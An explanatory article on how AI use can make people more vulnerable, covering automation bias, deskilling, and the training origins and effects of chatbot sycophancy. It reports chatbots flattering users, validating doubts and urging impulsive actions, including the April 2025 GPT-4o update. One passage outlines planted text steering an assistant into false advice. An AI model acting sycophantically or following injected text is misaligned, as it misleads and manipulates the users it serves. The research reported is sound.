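# How using AI can make people more vulnerable

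## What it means for AI to make a person vulnerable

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write, to look things up, to check their work and, increasingly, for company. Many of them use chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Using these systems can leave a person more exposed to harm than before. Someone who checks work with an AI system may stop catching the system's errors, or lose the skill they once used to check the work themselves. Someone who confides in a chatbot may come to need it, or the chatbot may confirm a false belief they hold. A system can also deceive or manipulate its user, either because someone built it to or as a side effect of training. At least 24% of adults in the United States already use chatbots for therapy or companionship, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United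 Nations' scientific panel on AI.

### Exposure, sensitivity and recovery

Climate researchers had to define "vulnerability" more precisely than everyday speech does before they could measure it. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defined a system's vulnerability by how much stress it is exposed to, how sensitive it is to that stress and how well it can adapt. *Modeling Sustainable Food Systems* applies nearly the same definition to food supply, calling the ability to adapt "recovery potential", and adds that exposure is necessary for harm but not enough to cause it.

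The scheme also applies to people who use AI. A person's vulnerability to a given harm is how exposed they are to it, how easily it affects them, and how poorly they could recover from it. If a chatbot wrongly says two medicines are safe to combine, a person's exposure depends on how often they ask chatbots such questions. Sensitivity varies among users, because a pharmacist would probably spot the mistake while a worried parent might act on it. Recovery depends on whether anyone notices in time and whether the damage is reversible.

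The climate panel later separated exposure from vulnerability and treated it as a different part of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) still includes exposure in vulnerability in its questions to experts about who is most vulnerable to AI. There is good reason to include it, because using AI changes how much people go on to use it.

Other definitions focus on the user's condition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, rates how far a user is in "a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy". Its lowest rating, "none", goes to people with a stable life, adequate support and good coping capacity. One example is a user who had a bad car accident three years earlier and still gets anxious on highways, but has been working through it with a therapist and is much better. The past harm does not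 make this user vulnerable, because they have the means to recover. A single rating per person can mislead, though, so it makes sense to ask what a person is vulnerable to and when. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same person may be hard to mislead about facts yet highly vulnerable to attachment, and that someone who is not vulnerable in January may be in March, after a divorce or a lost job.

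### A worked example: the nurse and the dose checker

Suppose a nurse makes 200 dose checks a year with an AI system that is wrong in 2% of them. The system makes four errors a year, and the ones she misses get through. For simplicity, assume that she never overrules the system when it is right.

| Situation | Errors the AI makes | Share the nurse misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
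| She checks the AI's work carefully | 4 | one quarter | 1 |
| Habit has dulled her checking | 4 | three quarters | 3 |
| Her habit stays, and the AI's error rate halves to 1% | 2 | three quarters | 1.5 |
| She works alone and errs in 3% of checks | none | does not apply | 6 |

A clinician who would let six errors through on her own lets three through with the AI, even after she gets used to it, so her patients are better off. But she is now three times as vulnerable to the AI, because she misses three quarters of its errors instead of the one quarter she missed at first. Only one of its errors got past her then, and more than one would get past her now even if the AI were twice as accurate. Total harm can therefore fall while vulnerability to the AI rises.

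This matters mainly because the AI's error rate could get worse. While the nurse misses only a quarter of the AI's errors, she does better with it than alone as long as it errs in fewer than 12% of checks. Once she misses three quarters, that threshold drops to 4%, and a bad software update could plausibly push a system with a 2% error rate past it. She may also be less able to recover if the system goes offline. If years of help have raised her own error rate from 3% to 5%, she will make errors at a rate of ten a year instead of six when she goes back to working alone.

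She would miss more over time partly because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI help. They corrected the AI's errors less often when correcting took extra effort, and also when they thought well of AI. Automation bias can lead people to do nothing as well as to do the wrong thing. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgment in nursing, describes a novice who puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". Improvement in the AI can add to the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that as systems become more capable, their remaining errors look more convincing and are harder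 to detect.

The nurse is hypothetical, but Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that found a similar pattern. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that the patient would need emergency care. Each case came with an AI prediction, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, and notes that contradicted them did little to help. The experiment measured participants' sensitivity to the AI's predictions at one moment, and ten cases are too few to show whether that sensitivity grows as people form a habit of using AI.

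*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that medication automation cut serious medication errors by 30% to 50%. It also found studies documenting automation bias, as well as harm to patients when systems failed or went down. This is roughly the nurse's situation, with fewer errors overall but some new ones that come from the machine.

### How this differs from attacks on AI systems

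Computer scientists also use "vulnerability" in AI, usually to mean a weakness in the system that an attacker can exploit. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) surveys threats to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It sorts attacks by the part of the system they affect, the boundary where hostile information gets in, the security property they break and the kind of agent researchers have tried them on. The scheme doesn't include the user's skills or state of mind, nor does it need to. Often the user is the attacker, as when someone rewords a forbidden request until a chatbot complies.

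System security and user vulnerability both matter when an attacker reaches a person through that person's own assistant. An assistant that reads web pages, emails or shared files may take in text that somebody planted there and then give its user a false recommendation, which looks to the user like the assistant's usual advice. Whether the false advice appears depends on the security of the system, and whether the user acts on it depends on how vulnerable the user is. If someone tampered with the nurse's dose checker so that it erred in 10% of checks, it would make 20 errors a year. A careful nurse would let five of them through. The nurse whose checking has become a habit would let 15 through, compared with the six errors she would have made alone.

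AI can make a person vulnerable even without a hostile outsider. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested chatbots by putting made-up medical terms in their questions. One misleading phrase could produce "a confident yet entirely wrong answer", according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. A patient who half-remembers a diagnosis could cause the same failure by accident. *The human firewall* (Beg, 2026) concludes that AI's influence on people goes beyond what traditional cybersecurity covers, and that people should be treated as defenders as well as points of failure. In the tampering example, careful checking stops 15 out of 20 errors, so a user's alertness is a safeguard, but using the system may weaken it.

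### Reliance, overreliance, dependence and deskilling

Writers on AI often run these four words together, although a person can show one without the others.

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, whether or not that is wise. It differs from trust, which is a state of mind, so someone in a hurry may rely on a system they do not much trust. Researchers commonly measure reliance by asking a person a question, showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise their answer. For numerical answers, they calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first answer. If someone first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 140 and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 0.75.

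Overreliance is accepting an output when it is wrong or unsuited to the task. The nurse relies on the dose checker every time she acts on its answer, but she overrelies on it only when she accepts one of its errors. A high weight of advice therefore doesn't show overreliance unless the advice was bad. It is easy to check whether a dose is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is much harder to judge relationship advice or career guidance, where there is no agreed right answer, and they suggest looking at outcomes instead, such as whether the user reached their goal and stayed well. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, in which people ignore good advice and lose its benefit.

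A person is dependent on an AI system when they function worse or become distressed without it. Dependence can be practical, as when office workers cannot finish the day's work during an outage, or emotional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought such as self-deception. A person may depend heavily on a chatbot even if all its answers are accurate.

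Deskilling is the decline of an ability a person once had, because an AI system now does the work. To detect it, a researcher has to compare how well the person does the task without AI before and after a period of use. A nurse who trained with the dose checker from her first day may be helpless without it, but she has not been deskilled, because she never acquired the skill. Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few people mind that calculators have slowed their mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about language models, which are not yet reliable across all the tasks people give them and which affect broad abilities such as critical reasoning and judgment. People also need these abilities to notice when the model is wrong.

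### Training on human approval

Chatbots also tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, whereas a dose checker's errors don't depend on what the nurse hopes to hear. This tendency in chatbots, called sycophancy, makes errors harder to catch, because people have little reason to check an answer that matches what they already believed.

The usual explanation is how companies train chatbots. Training has at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of instructions and good responses. In preference training, people choose which of two responses they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what people choose. The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which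 uses these choices to build a reward model that scores responses, then trains the chatbot to score well.

If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers will tend to get higher scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives mathematically when training on such scores makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, this happens if, among the answers the model might give to a user who has stated a belief, those that endorse the belief have a higher average score than those that don't. The model need not aim to please anyone, and the difference in score can be slight. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

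Preference training may not be the source of most sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages in the training of three families of openly released models, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu. It appeared mainly during pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training played a secondary role. This is compatible with the mathematical result, which concerns whether preference training makes sycophancy worse, not how much was already there. But if the measurements hold for commercial chatbots too, fixing the scores would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

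### Four views of where the vulnerability comes from

Researchers and policymakers disagree about the main source of the danger, and their positions fall into roughly four views:

- Certain groups of people are at risk, such as minors, older adults and people with mental illness, and they need more protection than everyone else.
- The design of AI systems creates the risk, a view close to that of Xu and colleagues, who borrow from philosophy the term "pathogenic" for vulnerability that something meant to help has created or worsened.
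- Relying on AI weakens human abilities, so that even capable and contented people become vulnerable through ordinary use.
- The danger is overstated, because serious harm is rare or poorly established and many users, like the nurse's patients, end up better off than they would have been without AI.

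## The view that certain groups of people are at risk

Some people think AI mainly endangers children, people with mental illness, isolated people and some older people. They want these groups to have extra protection when AI is involved, much as medical researchers and consumer lawyers were singling out groups for protection decades before chatbots existed. They can accept that a chatbot may mislead anyone, but they expect most adults to notice, or to recover if they don't. If they are right, serious harm should occur mostly within these groups.

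### Vulnerable research subjects and vulnerable consumers

In research ethics, the idea came from concerns about consent. According to *Vulnerability in Biomedical Research* (Iltis, 2024), ethicists have typically asked whether a person can give or withhold informed consent, and how likely researchers are to mislead or mistreat them. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for research in the United States, raised both concerns. It also warned against recruiting too many prisoners and other people in institutions. US rules later required additional safeguards for subjects whom researchers could easily pressure into taking part. The rules named prisoners, children, people with mental disabilities, pregnant women and those with little money or education. The government removed pregnant women from the list in 2017.

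Consumer law normally judges a commercial practice by how it would affect an imaginary "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and careful. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 makes an exception for identifiable groups who are especially easy to influence because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a trader could have foreseen the effect on such a group, a court judges the practice by how it would affect the group's average member. An advertisement that would fool few adults can therefore be unlawful because it would predictably fool eight-year-olds. The EU's AI Act similarly bans AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic situation.

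### Knowing the risk before the conversation starts

Defining vulnerability by group appeals to people who write rules. According to an essay on the legal blog Transformative Private Law, traits such as age and disability are easy to identify and fairly stable, so rules based on them are easy to apply. For example, a company that knows an account belongs to a ten-year-old can switch off romantic role-play from the start, without reading anything the child writes.

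A child's risk may never show in what the child types. Suppose a ten-year-old asks a chatbot for help with fractions every evening and one night adds, "do you like me?" An adult might type the same words as a joke, but the child may believe the answer. The child may also not know that the chatbot can be wrong about fractions. A safeguard triggered by signs of distress would not activate, because the messages show none.

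*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reviews research showing that lonely people tend to trust chatbots more and feel more connected to them. An older person with memory loss may be unable to check a claim against what they used to know, and a retired person who loses their savings has little time to earn them back. These people may ask a chatbot the same questions as anyone else, but a bad answer can affect them more easily or be harder for them to recover from.

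### How minors and distressed adults use chatbots

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports a survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, of a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, as had 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. This complicates the argument that companies can know the risk in advance, because many of the younger children must have got past an age limit or used someone else's account. But few of the young people seemed captivated. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of those surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without.

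Estimates of how many young people seek emotional support from chatbots vary widely. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support* (2026), Hannah Okechukwu and colleagues at the University of Oxford put the figure at 2.7%. The figure comes from a survey of 24,132 secondary school and college students in England, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, who responded during school hours between February and May 2025. Use was higher among ethnic minority and gender-diverse students and those facing more hardship. Dolan (2026) adds in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that nearly 8,000 other students stopped before reaching the relevant questions, and nobody knows how they would have answered.

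American surveys give much higher figures. In November 2025, researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, according to The Washington Times (2026). HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of them had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In an early 2025 survey, described in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, the figure was 13.1%. Some of the rise may come from differences in method, because the earlier survey drew on different panels and asked only about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous".

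The highest figure comes from a survey of more than 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). But the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, so they may not be typical.

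Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Okechukwu and colleagues asked students where they had found mental health support and offered chatbots as one option among many. A teenager who asked ChatGPT whether a failed chemistry test would ruin her grades might not tick that box, but she would say yes if asked whether she uses AI when stressed. The English figure is probably closer to the number who treat a chatbot as a source of care, while the American figures are probably closer to the number who ever bring it a worry.

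The American survey also supports the case for protecting groups. HealthDay reports that 63% of the young people who sought such advice from chatbots had told nobody. Parents and doctors can't respond to a risk they don't know about, but a rule based on age applies whether or not a young person tells anyone.

The most direct evidence on distressed adults comes from Israel, where the psychologist Dorit Hadar-Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 adults who used generative AI and measured their distress with a 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. They report in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* (2026) that 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of using AI this way. People who were anxious about their close relationships also sought support from AI more often, but largely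 because they were more distressed. People who tend to avoid closeness sought it less, even at the same level of distress.

*Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026), from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, gives more detail about the survey's method. The researchers used an online panel of people aged 18 to 70 in November 2025 and counted anyone who had sought psychological help from AI even once. Younger adults did so more often than older ones, so if older people are at special risk, heavier use for support is probably not the reason.

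*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects several other surveys of adults, which fit the same pattern only loosely. Among people with a past or present mental health condition, 49% of 499 Americans and 38% of 771 Dutch adults had used chatbots for support. In two larger samples of American adults in general, 24% and 35% had done so.

Heavy use by distressed people doesn't show that chatbots harm them. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults in which those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. Anxious people have more reason to ask about their health, so the link could arise even if the answers did no harm. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI when distressed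 had worse mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts, but its head of research told NPR that the data could not separate cause from effect. Surveys also can't show how chatbots respond to distressed users, though other researchers have tested this with simulated patients.

### Too broad and too narrow

In 2004 the ethicist Carol Levine and colleagues argued that the label "vulnerable" protects research subjects poorly. *Vulnerability to influence* summarizes their objections. The label is "too broad" because it stereotypes whole categories of people and could cover everyone. It is also "too narrow" because a committee that concentrates on who the subjects are may overlook features of the study that could harm any of them.

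Over-protection has a long history in medicine. *Social Media Recruitment as a Potential Trigger for Vulnerability* quotes guidelines from 2016 that describe how researchers used to exclude children, pregnant women and women of reproductive age from studies because this was the easiest way to protect them. As a result, doctors knew less about these groups' diseases, which the guidelines call "a serious injustice". *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* points out that calling a group vulnerable can also worsen stigma because the label is hard to remove.

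A chatbot that refused to discuss feelings with anyone under 18 could leave some of them with nobody to talk to. The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used AI for their mental health. Of these, 65% said they had nobody they trusted to confide in. In a separate survey, among English students who had used chatbots for support and rated the experience, 55.9% found it helpful and 12.8% found it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence that the chatbots did them good, because people may rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with them.

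A list of at-risk groups could leave out most of the people who seek support from AI. In the Israeli sample, 47.0% of severely distressed users sought such support, compared with 29.3% of the whole sample. At those rates, severely distressed users would make up at least half of those seeking support only if they were at least 31% of the sample (half of 29.3%, divided by 47.0%). If they were a smaller share, protection aimed only at them would miss most of the people who sought support, though those it reached might be the ones who stood to suffer most.

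### Layers instead of labels

The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed an alternative in 2009, under the slogan "layers, not labels". *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example that being a woman does not by itself make someone vulnerable, but a woman gains a layer of vulnerability if the laws where she lives restrict her reproductive rights. Poverty and illiteracy each add another layer. A person can gain or lose layers one at a time. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains two further parts of the theory. A "trigger" is a condition that turns a latent vulnerability into harm, and layers with "cascading effects" make other layers worse or create new ones.

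A 46-year-old accountant whose husband died six weeks ago might have no diagnosis, a good salary, and two years' experience using a chatbot at work. She might now talk to it about him at night, and one evening ask it whether to sell the house.

Neither the American research list nor the European directive has a category for a bereaved woman who turns to a chatbot for advice. Levine and colleagues complained of this kind of narrowness. Adding "bereaved people" to the list would cover her, but it would also cover a widower who has a large family around him and asks chatbots only for recipes, and nobody could say when either of them should come off it. Levine and colleagues would look instead at what she is using the chatbot for. She is seeking advice on a decision she can't easily reverse, late at night, without asking anyone else, and these facts are a better guide to her risk than any category.

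Luna's approach explains more about how the danger develops. The accountant's layers of vulnerability include her grief, living alone, and the trust she has built up in the chatbot over two years of good answers about tax. The trigger might be a buyer's offer that expires on Friday. Her habit of talking to the chatbot instead of her sister has cascading effects, because it is distancing her from the person most likely to question the sale. Somebody who wanted to help would probably start with that habit. If her sister came to stay, the accountant would be much safer, even though she would still be grieving just as much.

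This approach is difficult to apply because someone has to know each person's layers of vulnerability. An ethics committee can study a research plan before the research begins, but a chatbot company may not know about the accountant's bereavement until she mentions it. To look for layers in every user, the company would have to search private conversations and record people's griefs. Even then, it might miss the ten-year-old doing fractions, whose main layer is his age.

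Luna's approach can also make it harder to set priorities, since nearly everyone has some layer of vulnerability. As *Familiar ethical issues amplified* notes, Levine and colleagues had already warned that the concept of vulnerability stops being useful when it applies to everyone.

### Group membership as evidence

People can defend group protections without claiming that the list of vulnerable groups is complete. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* suggests that the label "vulnerable" is useful if it alerts people to problems they would otherwise miss. In *Group questions value of vulnerability designation*, Levine accepts special protections for children and wants clearer rules for research on people with mental illness, but also urges committees to consider how people are individually vulnerable.

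On one reading of this view, belonging to a group changes the estimate of someone's risk, and other facts change it further. Suppose that a chatbot feature would seriously harm 2% of adults and 10% of children, and that a recent death in the family multiplies the odds of harm by five. A bereaved adult's risk would then be about 9%, close to that of a child about whom nothing else is known, and a bereaved child's would be about 36%. A company that looked only at age would treat the bereaved adult as safe, and one that protected only users it knew were bereaved would leave most children unprotected.

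These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Measuring them would mean following the same users for months and recording their age, diagnoses, recent events and any harm that followed. If age and diagnosis alone predicted nearly all the serious harm, the case for concentrating on groups would be strong. If recent events improved the prediction a great deal, lists of at-risk groups would be missing people like the accountant. Fabes and colleagues think a recent experience such as a rejection probably changes how someone responds to a chatbot, but they propose this as something to study and have not tested it.

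## The view that the design of AI systems creates the risk

The way a chatbot talks to a person can make them easier to harm, as grief or youth can. People who hold the design view think vulnerability arises from the interaction between a person and a system, so a product can create it in someone who had no special weakness before using it. If they are right, the amount of harm should change when a company changes its product, even if the users stay the same.

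On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update unintentionally made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later. Few users can have changed much in those three days, but the system they were talking to had become more likely to lead them astray. OpenAI did not report how many users were harmed, so the episode shows that their exposure to risk changed, but not how much harm resulted.

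Designers can also reduce the risk. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that simple guardrails cut average sycophancy by 60.9% on prompts where users sought approval for an inflated view of themselves.

### Inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability

Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from a 2014 book by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, who sorted vulnerabilities by their source.

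Inherent vulnerability is the kind all people share, because everyone has a body that can fail, depends on other people and cares what others think. For example, almost anyone who asks a chatbot whether they behaved well in a quarrel would like to hear that they did, which makes them susceptible to flattery.

Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances and may last for days or years. A man who has just moved abroad and can't yet read the language might ask a chatbot to explain his lease because he has nobody else to ask. Once he has a few friends there, he will be less vulnerable to a wrong answer.

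Pathogenic vulnerability comes from something meant to help. Suppose the same man starts talking to a companion chatbot because he is lonely. Its replies may all be accurate and kind, but because it is always available, he stops going to the language class where he might have met people, and his loneliness lasts longer. Xu and colleagues argue that "misinformation" and "bias" are poor names for this kind of failure.

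Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds also distinguished dispositional vulnerability, which is a potential for harm, from occurrent vulnerability, which has materialised. In their example, all fertile women of childbearing age could face life-threatening complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is in danger depends on things like her health and how far she lives from a hospital.

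### Digital vulnerability

In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Helberger, Sax and colleagues used these distinctions to argue that European consumer law is wrong to treat vulnerable consumers as a special case, because most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable online. They call this condition "digital vulnerability" and describe it as architectural, relational and data-driven.

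This vulnerability is architectural because companies can keep redesigning the online settings in which people make choices. An app can show two versions of a screen to different users on the same afternoon, keep the one that sells more, and run another test the next day, whereas a supermarket can rearrange its shelves only now and then. This works even if no employee knows which human weakness the winning version exploits. Helberger and colleagues conclude that "vulnerabilities are the product of digital consumer markets" rather than an unfortunate side effect.

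The user's vulnerability is relational because it grows as they keep using a service. The company learns more about the user while the user learns little about the company, and leaving gets harder. The user's trust also grows, and a company can test what makes people trust an app without making the app more trustworthy.

It is data-driven because all this depends on information about users. Helberger and colleagues give the example of Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around to find virtual creatures. Players can pay small sums for "incubators", which hatch eggs as the players walk. The developer can change which creatures hatch, see how incubator sales change, and then offer a discount during an event built around the most popular creatures.

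These examples show that companies have the means and the motive to exploit people, but Helberger and colleagues did not measure how many people are harmed. They also wrote mainly about shops and apps, before ChatGPT existed. People may reveal more to a chatbot than to a game, since they tell it about their marriages and their health.

There is some evidence that information about a user makes chatbots more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited misplaced agreement, such as a false claim from a user who clearly wanted support. The models wrongly agreed about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came just before the message. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised agreement, even when it came from a different user, so information about the particular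 user does not fully explain the effect. The users were synthetic, and each model answered only one message at a time.

### Vulnerability situations

Xu and colleagues apply the philosophers' ideas to chatbots that speak warmly and remember their users. They propose that designers look for "vulnerability situations" instead of vulnerable people. A situation has four elements, and the bereaved accountant who asked a chatbot whether to sell her house shows all of them:

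- The user's condition includes her grief, her living alone and her history with the chatbot.
- The content is a request for advice on a large and nearly irreversible decision.
- The relational dynamic is the pattern that the conversations are building, in which the chatbot is replacing her sister.
- The institutional and technical context includes the chatbot's memory, its availability at any hour, the company's interest in keeping her talking and the absence of any human supervisor.

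Xu and colleagues also describe five types of situation, each with its own way for a sympathetic reply to do harm.

| Situation | What is at stake | How a sympathetic reply can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily safety | It soothes someone who needs urgent help, and they delay getting it |
| Emotional | The ability to manage feelings | Endless reassurance calms the user briefly and then increases the need for more |
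| Cognitive | The ability to form sound beliefs | Sympathy with a suspicion sounds like confirmation of it |
| Autonomy | Control over one's own decisions | The user hands over one choice after another, or mistakes the chatbot's preference for their own |
| Relational | Attachment and ties to other people | The chatbot becomes easier company than people, and friendships lapse |

One conversation can fall under several types. The accountant's conversation falls under at least the emotional, autonomy-related and relational types, and Xu and colleagues would have the chatbot meet the requirements of all three, starting with the most urgent. It might acknowledge her loss, describe the alternatives to selling and suggest that she talk to her sister before Friday.

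Xu and colleagues also partly answer the privacy problem with Luna's layers. They propose that a chatbot infer only what it needs for the reply, that users be able to dispute its assessment, and that the assessment expire when the situation ends. These limits are easier to apply to a medical emergency than to attachment, which they say becomes visible only over many conversations. To notice attachment, the system would have to remember something about the user for months. They acknowledge that current systems do not reliably meet their requirements.

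### Experiments on agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides some of the best evidence that chatbots can sway people outside the usual at-risk groups. The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

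In one example described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply was that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply was that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate. The test used GPT-4o and other models that are no longer the newest, so current rates may differ.

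Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either an agreeable or a critical chatbot.

On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot in the live chats rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. In a message to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical advice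 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable advice.

These judgments did not differ significantly by whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or by whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. The effects also held after the researchers accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. But some people were easier to sway than others, including those who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers wrote in the 2025 preprint of the same title that "anyone" could be susceptible, and softened this to "almost anyone" in *Science*.

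No group received neutral advice, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them humbler. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. The outcomes were mostly intentions, stated after one conversation about an everyday conflict. The results make it hard to argue that only certain groups are easily swayed, but they don't rule out that serious harm falls mainly on those groups.

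### From approval to a more agreeable product

A company could end up selling an overly agreeable chatbot without wanting to. Supporters of the design view describe a loop in which the company trains the chatbot to give answers users approve of, users approve of answers that agree with them and come back, and the company then tunes the chatbot on whatever brings users back.

Preference training is designed to reward responses that people approve of. OpenAI's April 2025 update added another reward, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

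Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of a reward that favours agreement depends on how likely the model already was to agree. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the higher scores of agreeable answers double the odds of agreement. A model that agreed half the time will then agree 67% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time. So if a model almost never agrees with a user who says Nice is the capital of France, training will barely change that, but it will have a much larger effect if the model is about equally likely to agree or disagree with a user about who caused a quarrel.

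The evidence that agreement wins approval is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection from the AI company Anthropic, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

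For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A company that learns from its own users' votes may therefore reward flattery on personal matters, while one that recruits its raters more carefully may avoid this. Like the Chatbot Arena voters, Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred agreeable replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. *Who's in Charge?* found that users also tended to give higher ratings to real conversations with more potential to disempower them.

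Rewards for approval can't explain all sycophancy, since *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that much of it appears before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly released models, some with only pre-training and some with later training as well. Even the models with only pre-training shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to someone, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with later training gave way more often than its pre-trained version. People who test a chatbot by pushing back are therefore relying on it to hold firm, which later training tends to make less likely. That later training includes supervised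 fine-tuning, so rewards for approval may not be the cause.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were about 13% more likely to return to the agreeable adviser with similar questions, but the researchers did not check whether they did. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed users' comments about ChatGPT, found that some users who noticed the flattery stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks.

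**The company adjusts the product based on whether people return.** OpenAI's account comes closest to documenting this step. Before releasing an update, the company tries it on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between answers and their "usage patterns". Some expert testers had said that the April 2025 model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI did not say, however, that it had trained the model to bring people back.

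*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a harmful feedback loop in which agreeable replies encourage users to return and confide more, and the system then uses what they have confided to steer them. The paper presents this as a possible mechanism to test and acknowledges that existing studies do not establish the full loop.

### Singling out susceptible users

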